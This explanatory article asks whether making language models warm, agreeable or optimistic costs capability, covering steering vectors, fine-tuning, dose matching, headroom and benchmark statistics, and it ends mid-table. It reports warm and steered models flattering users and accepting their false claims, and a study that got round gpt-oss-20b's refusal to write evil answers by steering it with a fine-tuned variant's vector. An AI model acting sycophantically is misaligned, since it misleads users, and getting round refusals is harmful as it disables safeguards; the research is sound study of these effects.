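# Do desirable character traits cost a language model capability?

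## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. The chatbots people use for advice, schoolwork and company are language models with further training. Their developers want them to come across as friendly, patient or upbeat, and have several ways to push them toward these traits. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that models pushed in this way perform worse on tasks.

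One of these results comes from *Persona Matters*, in which Wu and Henriksson (2026) had three language models answer short science and English questions for grades 8 to 10 while pushing them toward one of seven traits. The traits included optimism, sycophancy, humor, apathy and evil. Answer quality fell overall, though the largest model hardly changed. In the smallest model, quality also fell when the researchers pushed toward pessimism and toward the opposite of every other trait, including "serious" and "factual". A push toward factual answers ought not to make answers worse, so the drop in quality may come from the act of imposing a trait rather than from the trait itself.

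### What a developer can change

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers and passes a new list to the next. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

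A language model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text, so they differ from one question to the next. Its weights are the numbers the layers use to compute them. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same for every user and every question. The largest model in the school-test study has 32 billion weights.

Prompting changes only the text that the model reads. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, gives the example of a user who asks for an email in the voice of a burnt-out employee, summing up a month's work. Developers do the same thing through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Without the instruction, the model goes back to its usual manner.

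Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. A developer who wants a warmer model can collect ordinary conversations, rewrite the model's replies in a warmer style, and train the model to produce the rewritten replies. The model is then warm without being instructed to be. Lambert calls fine-tuning aimed at a model's personality "character training" and writes that, as of 2026, researchers do not know its core trade-offs or exactly how to study them. Companies do it anyway because users notice a model's personality.

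Steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers first have the model write some answers that show a trait and some that show its opposite. They record the activations in both cases, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a trait vector, the direction in activation space that separates text showing the trait from text showing its opposite. Then, as the model writes, they add a multiple of that vector at a chosen layer:

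new activations = old activations + α × trait vector

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it toward the opposite.

Steering takes little compute and is easy to reverse, so researchers like it for experiments. But the layers above the chosen one receive numbers that the earlier layers would never have produced, and nothing guarantees that these differ only in tone. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, because the weights that shape a friendly reply are largely the same ones the model uses for arithmetic and medical knowledge. A developer who uses either method to change a model's personality may therefore change other things as well.

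### Where agreeableness, warmth, politeness and optimism fit

A trait is a stable tendency in how a person or model behaves across situations. Psychologists most often describe human traits with the Big Five, broad dimensions that repeatedly appear when they analyze correlations among people's answers to personality questions. Everyone falls somewhere on each dimension, and most people are far from either end.

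| Dimension | High end | Low end | Narrower aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive | consistent | intellect, openness |
| Conscientiousness | dependable | careless | industriousness, orderliness |
| Extraversion | outgoing | solitary | enthusiasm, assertiveness |
| Agreeableness | compassionate | self-interested | compassion, politeness |
| Neuroticism | nervous | calm | volatility, withdrawal |

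The labels for the two ends come from work on trait vectors, as listed by Lambert. The last column is based on *Between facets and domains* (2007), an analysis of questionnaire answers from 481 people in which each dimension split into two distinct but correlated parts.

Politeness is one half of agreeableness, and a person can have a good deal of it without much compassion, the other half. *The psychology of professional and student actors* gives "I hate to seem pushy" as a sample questionnaire item for politeness and "I like to do things for others" as one for compassion. Someone who likes to do things for others may well point out a mistake that someone who hates to seem pushy might let pass.

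Warmth is also only part of agreeableness. Another analysis, *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures*, found five components: compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty. Warmth belongs with compassion and affability, but it has little to do with modesty and doesn't guarantee morality.

The best-known experiment on warm language models takes its definition of warmth from research on how people judge one another, not from the Big Five. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions, signaled by trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Warmth in this sense is an impression that users form, whereas agreeableness is a tendency in the one who acts. The two overlap only partly. For example,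 a questionnaire in *Identifying Moderators in the Link Between Workplace Discrimination and Health/Well-Being* counts "warm" toward agreeableness but "friendly" toward extraversion. A finding about warm models is therefore only limited evidence about agreeable ones.

Psychologists treat optimism, a lasting tendency to expect good outcomes, as a separate trait from the Big Five and measure it with its own questionnaire. A typical item is "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." Across five samples totaling 4,332 people, *Optimism and the Big Five factors of personality* (2011) reports strong positive relationships between optimism and four of the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (low neuroticism).

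Wu and Henriksson gave their models a narrower kind of optimism. They built the vector from answers that a model wrote under instructions to be optimistic and to highlight the potential for positive outcomes. This captures an optimistic way of writing, but the model may not also expect better outcomes, in the sense of giving them a higher probability. Gregory Serapio-García, a Cambridge researcher who helped to build a personality test for chatbots, similarly says in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself on a questionnaire as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks. Psychologists have decades of work linking people's questionnaire answers to their conduct, but researchers have to check that link each time they test a model.

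### What "cost" can mean

If a developer makes a model more agreeable and its score on a test drops, the model may have lost capability. For example, it may now fail a kind of algebra problem it used to solve, however the question is worded. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in the five models they had trained to be warm, using standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 percentage points on the knowledge test. But all five made more mistakes than before on free-text questions about medicine, common falsehoods and other topics, so something other than a general loss of ability had gone wrong.

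A model can keep an ability without using it in every answer. Often it is sycophantic instead, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. In an example from the warmth experiment, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. A model that answers "London" here but "Paris" when asked only the question has not lost the ability to answer correctly.

To find such cases, researchers have to establish what the model knows. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does this by counting only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. It also separates agreement with a false claim from lavish praise of the user, since a model can call someone brilliant and still give the right answer.

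Going along with the user can also be reasonable. People who are unsure of an answer give some weight to what others tell them, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) attributes a model's conformity partly to its own uncertainty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) added a wrong answer to factual questions and varied who endorsed it. The more accurate the stated source, the more often models adopted its answer. On this view, the model is right to take in evidence from the conversation, but it gives the user's opinion far too much weight.

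*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) separates sycophancy from ordinary kindness with three conditions, all of them necessary: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves; the model has shifted toward it; and the shift has damaged the model's independent judgment. Politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy do not meet the last condition on their own, so warmth does not by definition make a model sycophantic. If warm models turn out to be more sycophantic, that is an empirical finding about how developers make them or about what else comes with warmth.

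An answer can also be correct but less suited to its purpose. Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and recommends picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Neither contains an error. Most people in that state would probably prefer the warm reply, but an engineer who wants the name of a missing file would rather just get the name, so whether warmth improves an answer depends on the job.

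A single test score can mix a model's capability with the way it presents its answers. Some automatic tests require the answer in a fixed form, such as a letter in parentheses, and give no credit for a right answer in any other form. A chatty model could lose points this way and appear to have become less capable.

### Trait cost and intervention cost

Trait cost is the loss in performance caused by the trait itself. Intervention cost is the loss caused by the method a developer used to impose the trait, so imposing a different trait with the same method would cause it too.

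Some failures suggest at a glance whether the trait or the method used to instill it is responsible. If an agreeable model accepts a user's false premise, it is natural to suspect the trait, because agreeableness in people centers on wanting to keep the peace. But Wu and Henriksson also found steered models that contradicted themselves or included their planning notes in the answer, and neither optimism nor humor requires a model to do that.

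Test scores are harder to interpret. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, induced high and low versions of each of the Big Five personality traits by boosting or suppressing selected units inside several models. All ten settings lowered the average score on a test of multi-step reasoning, and all ten raised it on a test of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. Chen and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign that induced personality acts on the model's cognition as a whole. A simpler explanation is that the shared effect comes mostly from the intervention itself, since careless and dependable models both got worse at the same test. But the settings differed in how much they lowered reasoning scores, and the traits may explain part of that difference.

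Even if strengthening and weakening a trait both reduce a model's capability, the trait itself could be the cause. A person can be too trusting or too suspicious for a job, and a model that starts near a good level of the trait could likewise get worse in either direction.

Other cases fall between the two. People who want to seem warm often soften the truth, so warm-sounding text may contain more white lies than other text, and a model that learns the warmth may also learn the lies. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation of their results. They suggest training on examples of disagreement that is both warm and honest, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If that worked, the loss would have come from the white lies that often accompany warmth in ordinary writing, and a developer could avoid it without giving up the warmth.

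The difference determines what developers can do next. If they face an intervention cost, they can keep the trait and change the method, for example by steering less strongly, choosing another layer, or using better examples. Changing the method does not remove a trait cost, so developers have to accept less of the trait or keep it only for jobs where its benefits justify the lost capability. A company that sells one model for both companionship and medical questions may find that choice uncomfortable.

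The difference also matters for a wider argument about AI safety. An aligned model is, roughly, one that acts as its developers and users intend, and the alignment tax is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model aligned. If desirable traits themselves reduce capability, some of that tax may be unavoidable, at least where alignment requires those traits. But if most of the loss comes from crude methods, the tax should fall as the methods improve.

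## How a trait is imposed, and how strongly

Most of the steering studies build their trait vectors with the method introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *PERSONA* to make vectors for both ends of each Big Five dimension. Wu and Henriksson used it for the seven traits in their school test.

### Building a trait vector

The method begins with two sets of instructions, one to show the trait and the other to show its opposite. For impoliteness, Wu and Henriksson instructed the model to be blunt "without concern for social niceties or courtesy", and for the opposite they instructed it to be polite. They used five wordings for each side so that the vector would depend less on any one phrasing.

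The model then answers the same questions under both sets of instructions, so the questions' subject matter should largely cancel out when the researchers subtract one set of activations from the other. Wu and Henriksson used 20 questions per trait, chosen to bring the trait out.

Next, a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for trait expression and for coherence. Wu and Henriksson kept only answers that scored at least 50 on both. This removes answers in which the model ignored its instruction or wrote nonsense.

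Sometimes the model refuses to write the answers needed to build the vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but it refused to write evil answers, so they had nothing to average. They instead built the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model that would write such answers. When they added this vector to the original model, it produced evil answers too.

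Finally, the researchers run the surviving answers through the model and record the activations, written h, at a chosen layer. They average over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each set, and subtract:

v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h with opposite)

In this notation, steering at that layer becomes:

h′ = h + αv

The vector captures everything that differed between the two sets of answers. If the optimistic answers were also longer and vaguer than the pessimistic ones, the vector will partly encode length and vagueness too.

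A large difference between the two averages does not make a vector steer well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered one model toward 50 behaviors and found no relation between the size of the difference and how strongly the behavior appeared (a correlation of −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared difference by the scatter of the activations within each set. That ratio correlated at 0.76 with how readily six models changed their multiple-choice answers under steering. The two results are compatible if steering depends on how cleanly the sets separate, though only the first study scored free text.

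The choice of layer also matters. Wu and Henriksson steered each model near its middle layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four models and found that the best layers were between a third and a half of the way up in three models, but about two thirds of the way up in the fourth. Steering near the middle therefore suits some models better than others.

### Neurons and autoencoder features

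Researchers can also change individual neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. Researchers usually find neurons whose activations differ between text with the trait and text with its opposite, then raise, lower or fix those activations while the model runs. Chen and colleagues imposed their Big Five settings this way.

Choosing the right neurons is hard. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to concepts such as Paris. The best neurons scored about 6 at distinguishing their concept on the text used to select them, but about 2 on new text. Adding a vector brought up the concept in the model's writing, but holding the most selective neuron at a set value only damaged the writing. These experiments used concepts and single neurons, so a larger group of neurons might work better for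 a trait.

Part of the difficulty is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a list much longer than the activations themselves. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, describe the basic version, which has two steps:

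f = σ(h × W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = f × W_dec + b_dec

The first line turns the activations h into feature values f. The function σ sets negative values to zero, so many features are off at any moment. The second line tries to rebuild the activations from the features, and ĥ is the attempt. Training adjusts both sets of weights (W) and offsets (b) to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. When this works, a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name.

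To find features for the Big Five personality traits, Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that describe the same situation but opposite behavior, for example outgoing and reserved. They looked for features that were often active for one behavior and rarely for the other, then steered with each candidate and kept those that changed the model's answers steadily as the steering strength increased. This second test was necessary because many features that responded to a trait in the input had little effect on the output.

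Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and steering with a feature again means adding a vector. Zhang and colleagues multiply the direction by α times the highest value the feature reached during training, so α = 1 adds the feature at that value. This gives α a clearer meaning than it has for an ordinary trait vector, but α = 1 can still steer the model much more strongly with one feature than with another.

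### Fine-tuning on rewritten answers

Fine-tuning starts from examples instead of a vector, such as ordinary answers that a language model has rewritten to show the trait. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach for emotions, with everyday sentences worded both neutrally and emotionally. Fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the rewritten text, including any facts that the rewriting made vague.

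Updating all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The developer can store this small addition separately and remove it later. It can still change the model's behavior a great deal, because every token that reaches the layer passes through the altered matrix.

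How strongly fine-tuning imposes a trait depends on how strongly the examples show it, how large each update to the weights is, and how long training lasts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues controlled the strength of an emotion through the number of training steps. The emotion grew fairly smoothly with more steps in ordinary training on examples, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed it unpredictably and made the writing worse.

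They also treated badly degraded writing as a failure of the method and dropped any setting that scored below 4 out of 5 for fluency. This is sensible for comparing usable methods, but it leaves out some of the largest capability losses from intervention. A study that keeps every setting will report a higher average loss even if its methods are no worse.

### Why the same α can be a different dose

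A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Steering shifts the model's activations by α times the length of the trait vector, and the effect of this shift depends partly on how long the activations already are.

Suppose a model's activations have length 100 at some layer, its trait vector for politeness has length 5, and its vector for humor has length 20. A researcher steers toward each trait with α = 2. The politeness push has length 10, or 10% of the activations, and the humor push has length 40, or 40%. If each vector is at right angles to the activations, the politeness push turns them by about 6 degrees and the humor push by about 22. If the humorous model then does worse on a test, humor may be no more harmful than politeness, since the researcher pushed four times as hard toward humor.

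Real vectors differ this much even within one model. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares several vectors for refusal, the tendency to decline a request. Their lengths in one model range from 2.8 to 5.9. The push needed to flip the model between refusing and complying was nearly the same for every vector, but the α needed to produce that push varied about threefold, mostly because the vectors differed in length. A researcher who compared only the α values would have concluded that the longer vectors worked better.

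Differences in scale between models can be far greater. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), the typical vector separating two groups of medical notes has length 18.1 in Qwen3-8B and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B. A push large enough to steer Qwen changed 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma, while a random push changed 12. When the researchers scaled the push to Gemma's own vectors, it changed 118.

Steering with raw vectors and a fixed α can produce false findings about model size. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models of several sizes this way, and the larger models seemed easier to steer. But the length of the vector relative to the activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the models, with no clear relation to size. When they scaled the steering to the activations and chose the layer and strength on separate examples, they found no significant trend. Vector length was only part of the problem,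 since changing how they scored the effect also removed the trend.

Wu and Henriksson used raw vectors at α = 2 for every trait and model to make the results comparable. Their largest model hardly changed, which may mean that steering affects large models less, or only that the vector was smaller relative to that model's activations. Their ranking of traits by harm could likewise reflect differences in vector size rather than in the traits themselves.

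How strongly a trait is imposed also depends on how many layers are steered. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that useful strengths ran from about 1 to 8 when they added vectors at two neighboring layers, but strengths between 0.2 and 0.8 already damaged the writing when they added vectors at every layer.

### Three ways to match doses

The simplest option is to fix α, which is easy to report and repeat. A common improvement is to rescale every trait vector to the same length first. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) does this and caps all its pushes with one setting of 8.0. Rescaling removes differences in length between trait vectors, but activations also vary in length between models, so a push of length 8 can be large relative to one model's activations and trivial relative to another's.

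Researchers can instead fix the relative length, meaning the length of the push as a fraction of the length of the activations. Raj first gives all the vectors in a layer the same length and then reports

η = |α| × (length of v) ÷ (average length of h)

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's activations. Relative length is a reasonable guide to how much a push disturbs the model. In Raj's experiments, models got worse at predicting ordinary text as η rose, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But two pushes of equal relative length can produce very different amounts of their traits.

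The third option is to fix how strongly the model expresses the trait. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Persona Dosing* because a steering strength has "no intrinsic behavioral meaning". They measure the trait score at 13 strengths on ten questions, fit a curve that never falls, and use it to find the strength that should give a requested score. They then test that strength on ten other questions. With a steering network they trained for this, the average scores were within about 5 to 6 points of the requested score. With ordinary trait vectors, which they calibrated in one model, the average error was 8.2 points.

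The table continues the invented example, with made-up trait scores, to show how much the choice matters.

| What the researcher fixes | α (politeness, humor) | Push as a share of activations | Trait score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2 and 2 | 10% and 40% | 45 and 75 |
| Relative length | 2 and 0.5 | 10% and 10% | 45 and 30 |
| Trait expression | 3 and 1 | 15% and 20% | 60 and 60 |

No row makes everything equal. A researcher who wants to know whether humor does more damage than another change of the same size needs the second row. A company that wants to know how much capability a model loses when given a certain amount of humor needs the third. The first row is no help with either question unless the vectors happen to have similar lengths. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by reporting α, relative length and trait score together.

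Matching models on trait expression has its own problems. A judge scores politeness and humor with different guides, so nobody knows whether a 60 on each represents equal amounts of the two traits. Two steering strengths can also produce the same score, since Bas and Novak found that trait expression rose and then fell as α increased, while coherence only fell. A fair comparison would use the lower strength, because the higher one could leave the model nearly incoherent.

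Some studies impose a trait as strongly as they can while keeping answers readable. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) selects the layer and steering strength α that give the highest trait expression among settings where coherence averages at least 75 out of 100. This rules out gibberish, but different traits end up being imposed at different strengths, and a coherent answer can still be wrong.

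Sometimes researchers cannot match trait scores across methods. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning raised expression of several unwanted traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Ordinary steering of the original models did not reach the upper range at any setting. The researchers therefore could not compare the two methods at equal trait expression, and any difference in side effects might have come from how strongly the models expressed the traits.

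### Headroom

Headroom is the room a model has left to show more of a trait. Developers train assistant models to be helpful and considerate, so these models often have little headroom for the traits that people want in an assistant. Feng and colleagues measured trait expression before steering and again at α = 2:

| Trait | Before steering | At α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 97.1 |
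| Dependable | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 20.8 |

Steering toward carelessness raised the judge's score for that trait by 93 points, while steering toward compassion raised the compassion score by 6. Steering toward dependability did not raise the dependability score at all, though it still changed the model's activations. If the "dependable" model then did worse on a test, extra dependability could hardly be the reason. But a score near 100 may reflect the limits of the judge's scale. A model that already scores 97 for compassion might still become gushing with little change in its score.

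Optimism has the same problem. Jin and colleagues set target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for seven traits in three models. For optimism, the method could reach only one of the four targets in each model, because the models were already fairly optimistic and the method could only increase a trait. Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found that models start out high in agreeableness, which limits how much steering can raise it.

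The broadest evidence on headroom comes from an audit Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026. They built vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and raised α from 0 to 2.5. The traits covered general personality, therapy, elementary teaching and work as an autonomous agent. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. Most of the rest were "intractable", meaning the method could not bring them out.

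All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. So were most of the teaching traits, including patience and gentleness. Both models already showed the same six of the 17 therapy traits, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable.

Exaggerated and undesirable styles were the easiest to add. In Qwen3-8B, the largest average gains were for hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), rigid adherence to a protocol (39) and hallucination, or making things up (39). In gpt-oss-20b, hyperbole again gained the most, followed by playfulness, excessive validation and sycophancy. Optimism started at 76 in that model and gained only 10 points.

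Low starting scores explain much of this pattern, since a trait that starts at 90 cannot gain 40 points. They do not explain all of it, because self-interest started low in Feng and colleagues' test and barely changed. Zeng and colleagues also used the same values of α for every trait without equalizing the vectors' lengths, so differences in length may partly explain the exact ranking.

Steering a model toward a trait can even reduce that trait. At the highest strength, steering gpt-oss-20b toward empathy lowered its empathy score by 8 points on average, and steering it toward humor lowered its humor score by 27. A study that labeled these models "empathetic" and "humorous" and then tested their reasoning would be measuring the effects of steering on models that had less of the labeled trait than before.

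When a model already scores near the top of the scale for a trait, a researcher can steer it away from the trait instead. At α = −1, compassion in Feng and colleagues' model fell from 90.8 to 71.8, three times the increase that α = 2 produced. A researcher would learn more about the effect of compassion by comparing the model at those two scores than by trying to raise the higher one by a few points.

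## Measuring the cost and finding its cause

A researcher can give the same test to two versions of a model that differ in a trait. If the version with more of the trait scores lower, the gap may be due to chance or a quirk of the scoring. After ruling out both, the researcher still has to find out whether the trait caused the gap.

### What each kind of test can reveal

Most studies use multiple-choice questions. The best-known set, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. A drop in score suggests that the model has lost some knowledge or some ability to apply it. Where the test allows it, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reading off the probability that the model gives to the correct letter instead of having it write an answer, because this removes the randomness of picking a token. However, this method can't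 detect how the trait affects the model's writing.

Answer labels can also make steering results misleading. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a large average steering effect on questions with labeled answers, 4.94 on a standardized scale. When the labels were reversed, the average effect was zero. The vectors had apparently encoded the label along with the behavior. On a knowledge test, steering toward the letter A would lower a model's score even if its knowledge were intact.

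When a model solves a math problem step by step, one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so math tests can reveal damage too slight to change a multiple-choice answer. Raj chose steering strengths to keep accuracy on each of three multiple-choice tests from falling by more than 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, still fell by 10.24 points on average.

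Open-ended questions, which a grader marks against a rubric, can reveal failures that one-letter answers cannot, such as an essay that contradicts itself or invents its evidence. In Raj's free-text test, one of the four models sometimes kept writing until it hit a limit of 4,096 tokens. But researchers can't tell from a low mark whether the model lacked the knowledge or presented it poorly.

Researchers test for sycophancy by asking the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a false belief, as in the example about the capital of France.

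| Test | Cost it can reveal | Cost it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Lost knowledge | Bad writing, sycophancy |
| Worked mathematics | Lost ability to reason through several steps | Sycophancy, poor fit to the user's purpose |
| Open-ended writing with a rubric | Incoherent or unsuitable answers | Sycophancy, if no user states a view |
| False belief from the user, with a neutral version | Ability the model has but doesn't use | Poor fit to the user's purpose |

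A trait can raise one of these scores and lower another, so a broad set of tests is safer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) studied warm models using 11 datasets with 6,716 questions. But averaging over such a set can hide a loss of capability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) looked for changes in behavior after fine-tuning. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of the seven did.

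Kaplan also found that the effects of training can depend on whether a model's reasoning is switched on. He took a model that can reason before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Reasoning might also hide damage done by a trait, so it makes sense to test such models both ways.

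### Scoring traps

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered two Llama models toward 14 styles, such as humorous, empathetic and concise, and gave them 171 MMLU questions. The models had to mark their final choice with an answer tag so that a scoring program could find it. The researchers counted responses without the tag as wrong because missing tags mostly occurred in incoherent responses. This is a fair way to test whether a steered model is usable, but a rambling model may still have known the answer, so the score can overstate how much knowledge it lost.

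*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) follows the opposite rule and leaves out responses that contain no readable answer. This can overstate a damaged model's score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves the tag off the other 20. It scores 60% under the first rule and 75% under the second. The choice hardly mattered in that study, where 99.9% of responses had a readable answer, but some other models give readable answers far less often. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple pattern-matching program failed on 0.1% of MMLU responses from one model with 27 billion weights and on 21.8% from a Llama model with 3 billion.

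Strong models also lose points to format failures when the format is harder. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, better answer extraction alone raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Researchers could easily blame a gap of that size on a trait. They can guard against this by reporting format failures separately, as *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) does by giving the share of responses that do not begin with any valid answer.

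Another language model usually does the rubric grading, and its scores can depend on how an answer sounds or looks. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that treat polite or emotional wording as a sign of quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose formatted text over plain prose with identical content 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who read the same pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

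Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. This holds only for biases that affect both sets of answers equally. If a study makes a model more polite, a judge biased toward politeness gives extra marks mainly to the polite version, so the study underestimates how much capability the model lost. To measure this bias, a researcher could write pairs of answers that state the same facts, one in a warm tone and one in a neutral tone, and have the judge score them for correctness. Any consistent gap between the two tones would be bias. Shi and colleagues made such pairs, but used them to check their ratings of empathy.

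A prompt that asks for a trait can change a model's accuracy for reasons other than the trait. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a detailed prompt asking for warmth, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.0% to 64.6%. They think the prompt probably gave the model a structure for its reasoning. Warmth is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o-mini got worse at the same test as its prompts became warmer, and the prompt that helped Llama with mathematics halved its score on medical reasoning. To separate the effects of warmth and structure, researchers need a second prompt that is equally long and detailed but doesn't ask for warmth.

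### How much of the difference is chance

Suppose a model answers 64% of 171 questions correctly, as the smaller Llama did before Sprejer and colleagues steered it. Another 171 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller gives

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

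where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 171) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 57% to 71%.

The steered model's score also has a standard error of about 3.7 points. If the researcher treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5.2 points. A 5-point drop for a single trait is then about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

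Steering lowered this model's average accuracy by about 18 points, from 64.1% to 46.3%. That drop is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Chance could explain the small differences between styles. The model scored 61.4% when steered to be persuasive and 60.8% when steered to be concise, a difference of one question.

Both versions answered the same questions, however, so the researcher can make a paired comparison by subtracting one version's score from the other's on each question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. Suppose that, out of 171 questions, steering makes a model miss 11 it used to get right and get 2 right that it used to miss. The net loss is 9 questions, or 5.3 points, with a standard error of only 2.1 points, so chance would rarely produce it. If the model had instead lost 40 questions and gained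 31, the net loss would be the same, but the standard error would be 4.9 points. Pairing therefore helps most when the two versions agree on most questions.

Repeated answers to the same prompt generally provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different prompts. Wu and Henriksson collected ten answers to each of ten prompts in every setting, and compared settings with a test that treats the 100 answers in each as independent, unpaired samples. But if steering makes the model write worse on one essay topic, all ten answers on that topic are affected.

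Miller's formulas show how much this matters. The uncertainty in an average score has one part that comes from which questions are on the test and another from the model's varying answers to each:

standard error = √((variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n)

K is the number of answers per question. Miller's illustration uses right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, which gives a variance of 1/12 between questions' expected scores and an average variance of 1/6 between answers to the same question. With ten questions and ten answers to each, the standard error is 10 points. A researcher who treated the 100 answers as independent would calculate it as 5 points. Even with unlimited answers to each question, the standard error would fall only to 9.1 points.

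The 100 answers can support a claim about those ten prompts, but they are closer to ten pieces of evidence for a claim about schoolwork in general. Kaplan applies this rule to his own test by counting the six wordings he uses for most questions as one unit. The same problem arises when several questions share a reading passage. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test.

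Testing many traits also raises the chance of finding a false effect. If none of 14 traits had an effect, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Comparing every pair among 14 steered settings and the unsteered model takes 105 tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting one statistical model to all the scores.

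Small studies can also miss real losses in capability. Kaplan recommends comparing two batches of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. A report of "no significant effect" from ten prompts means little without that estimate.

### Controls

Even a drop that chance cannot explain may come from the intervention and not the trait. Researchers have four main controls for this.

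| Control | Result that points to the trait | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward the opposite trait | Only one direction lowers the score | Any push along this vector does the damage |
| Random vectors of equal length | They do little damage | Any push of this length does the damage |
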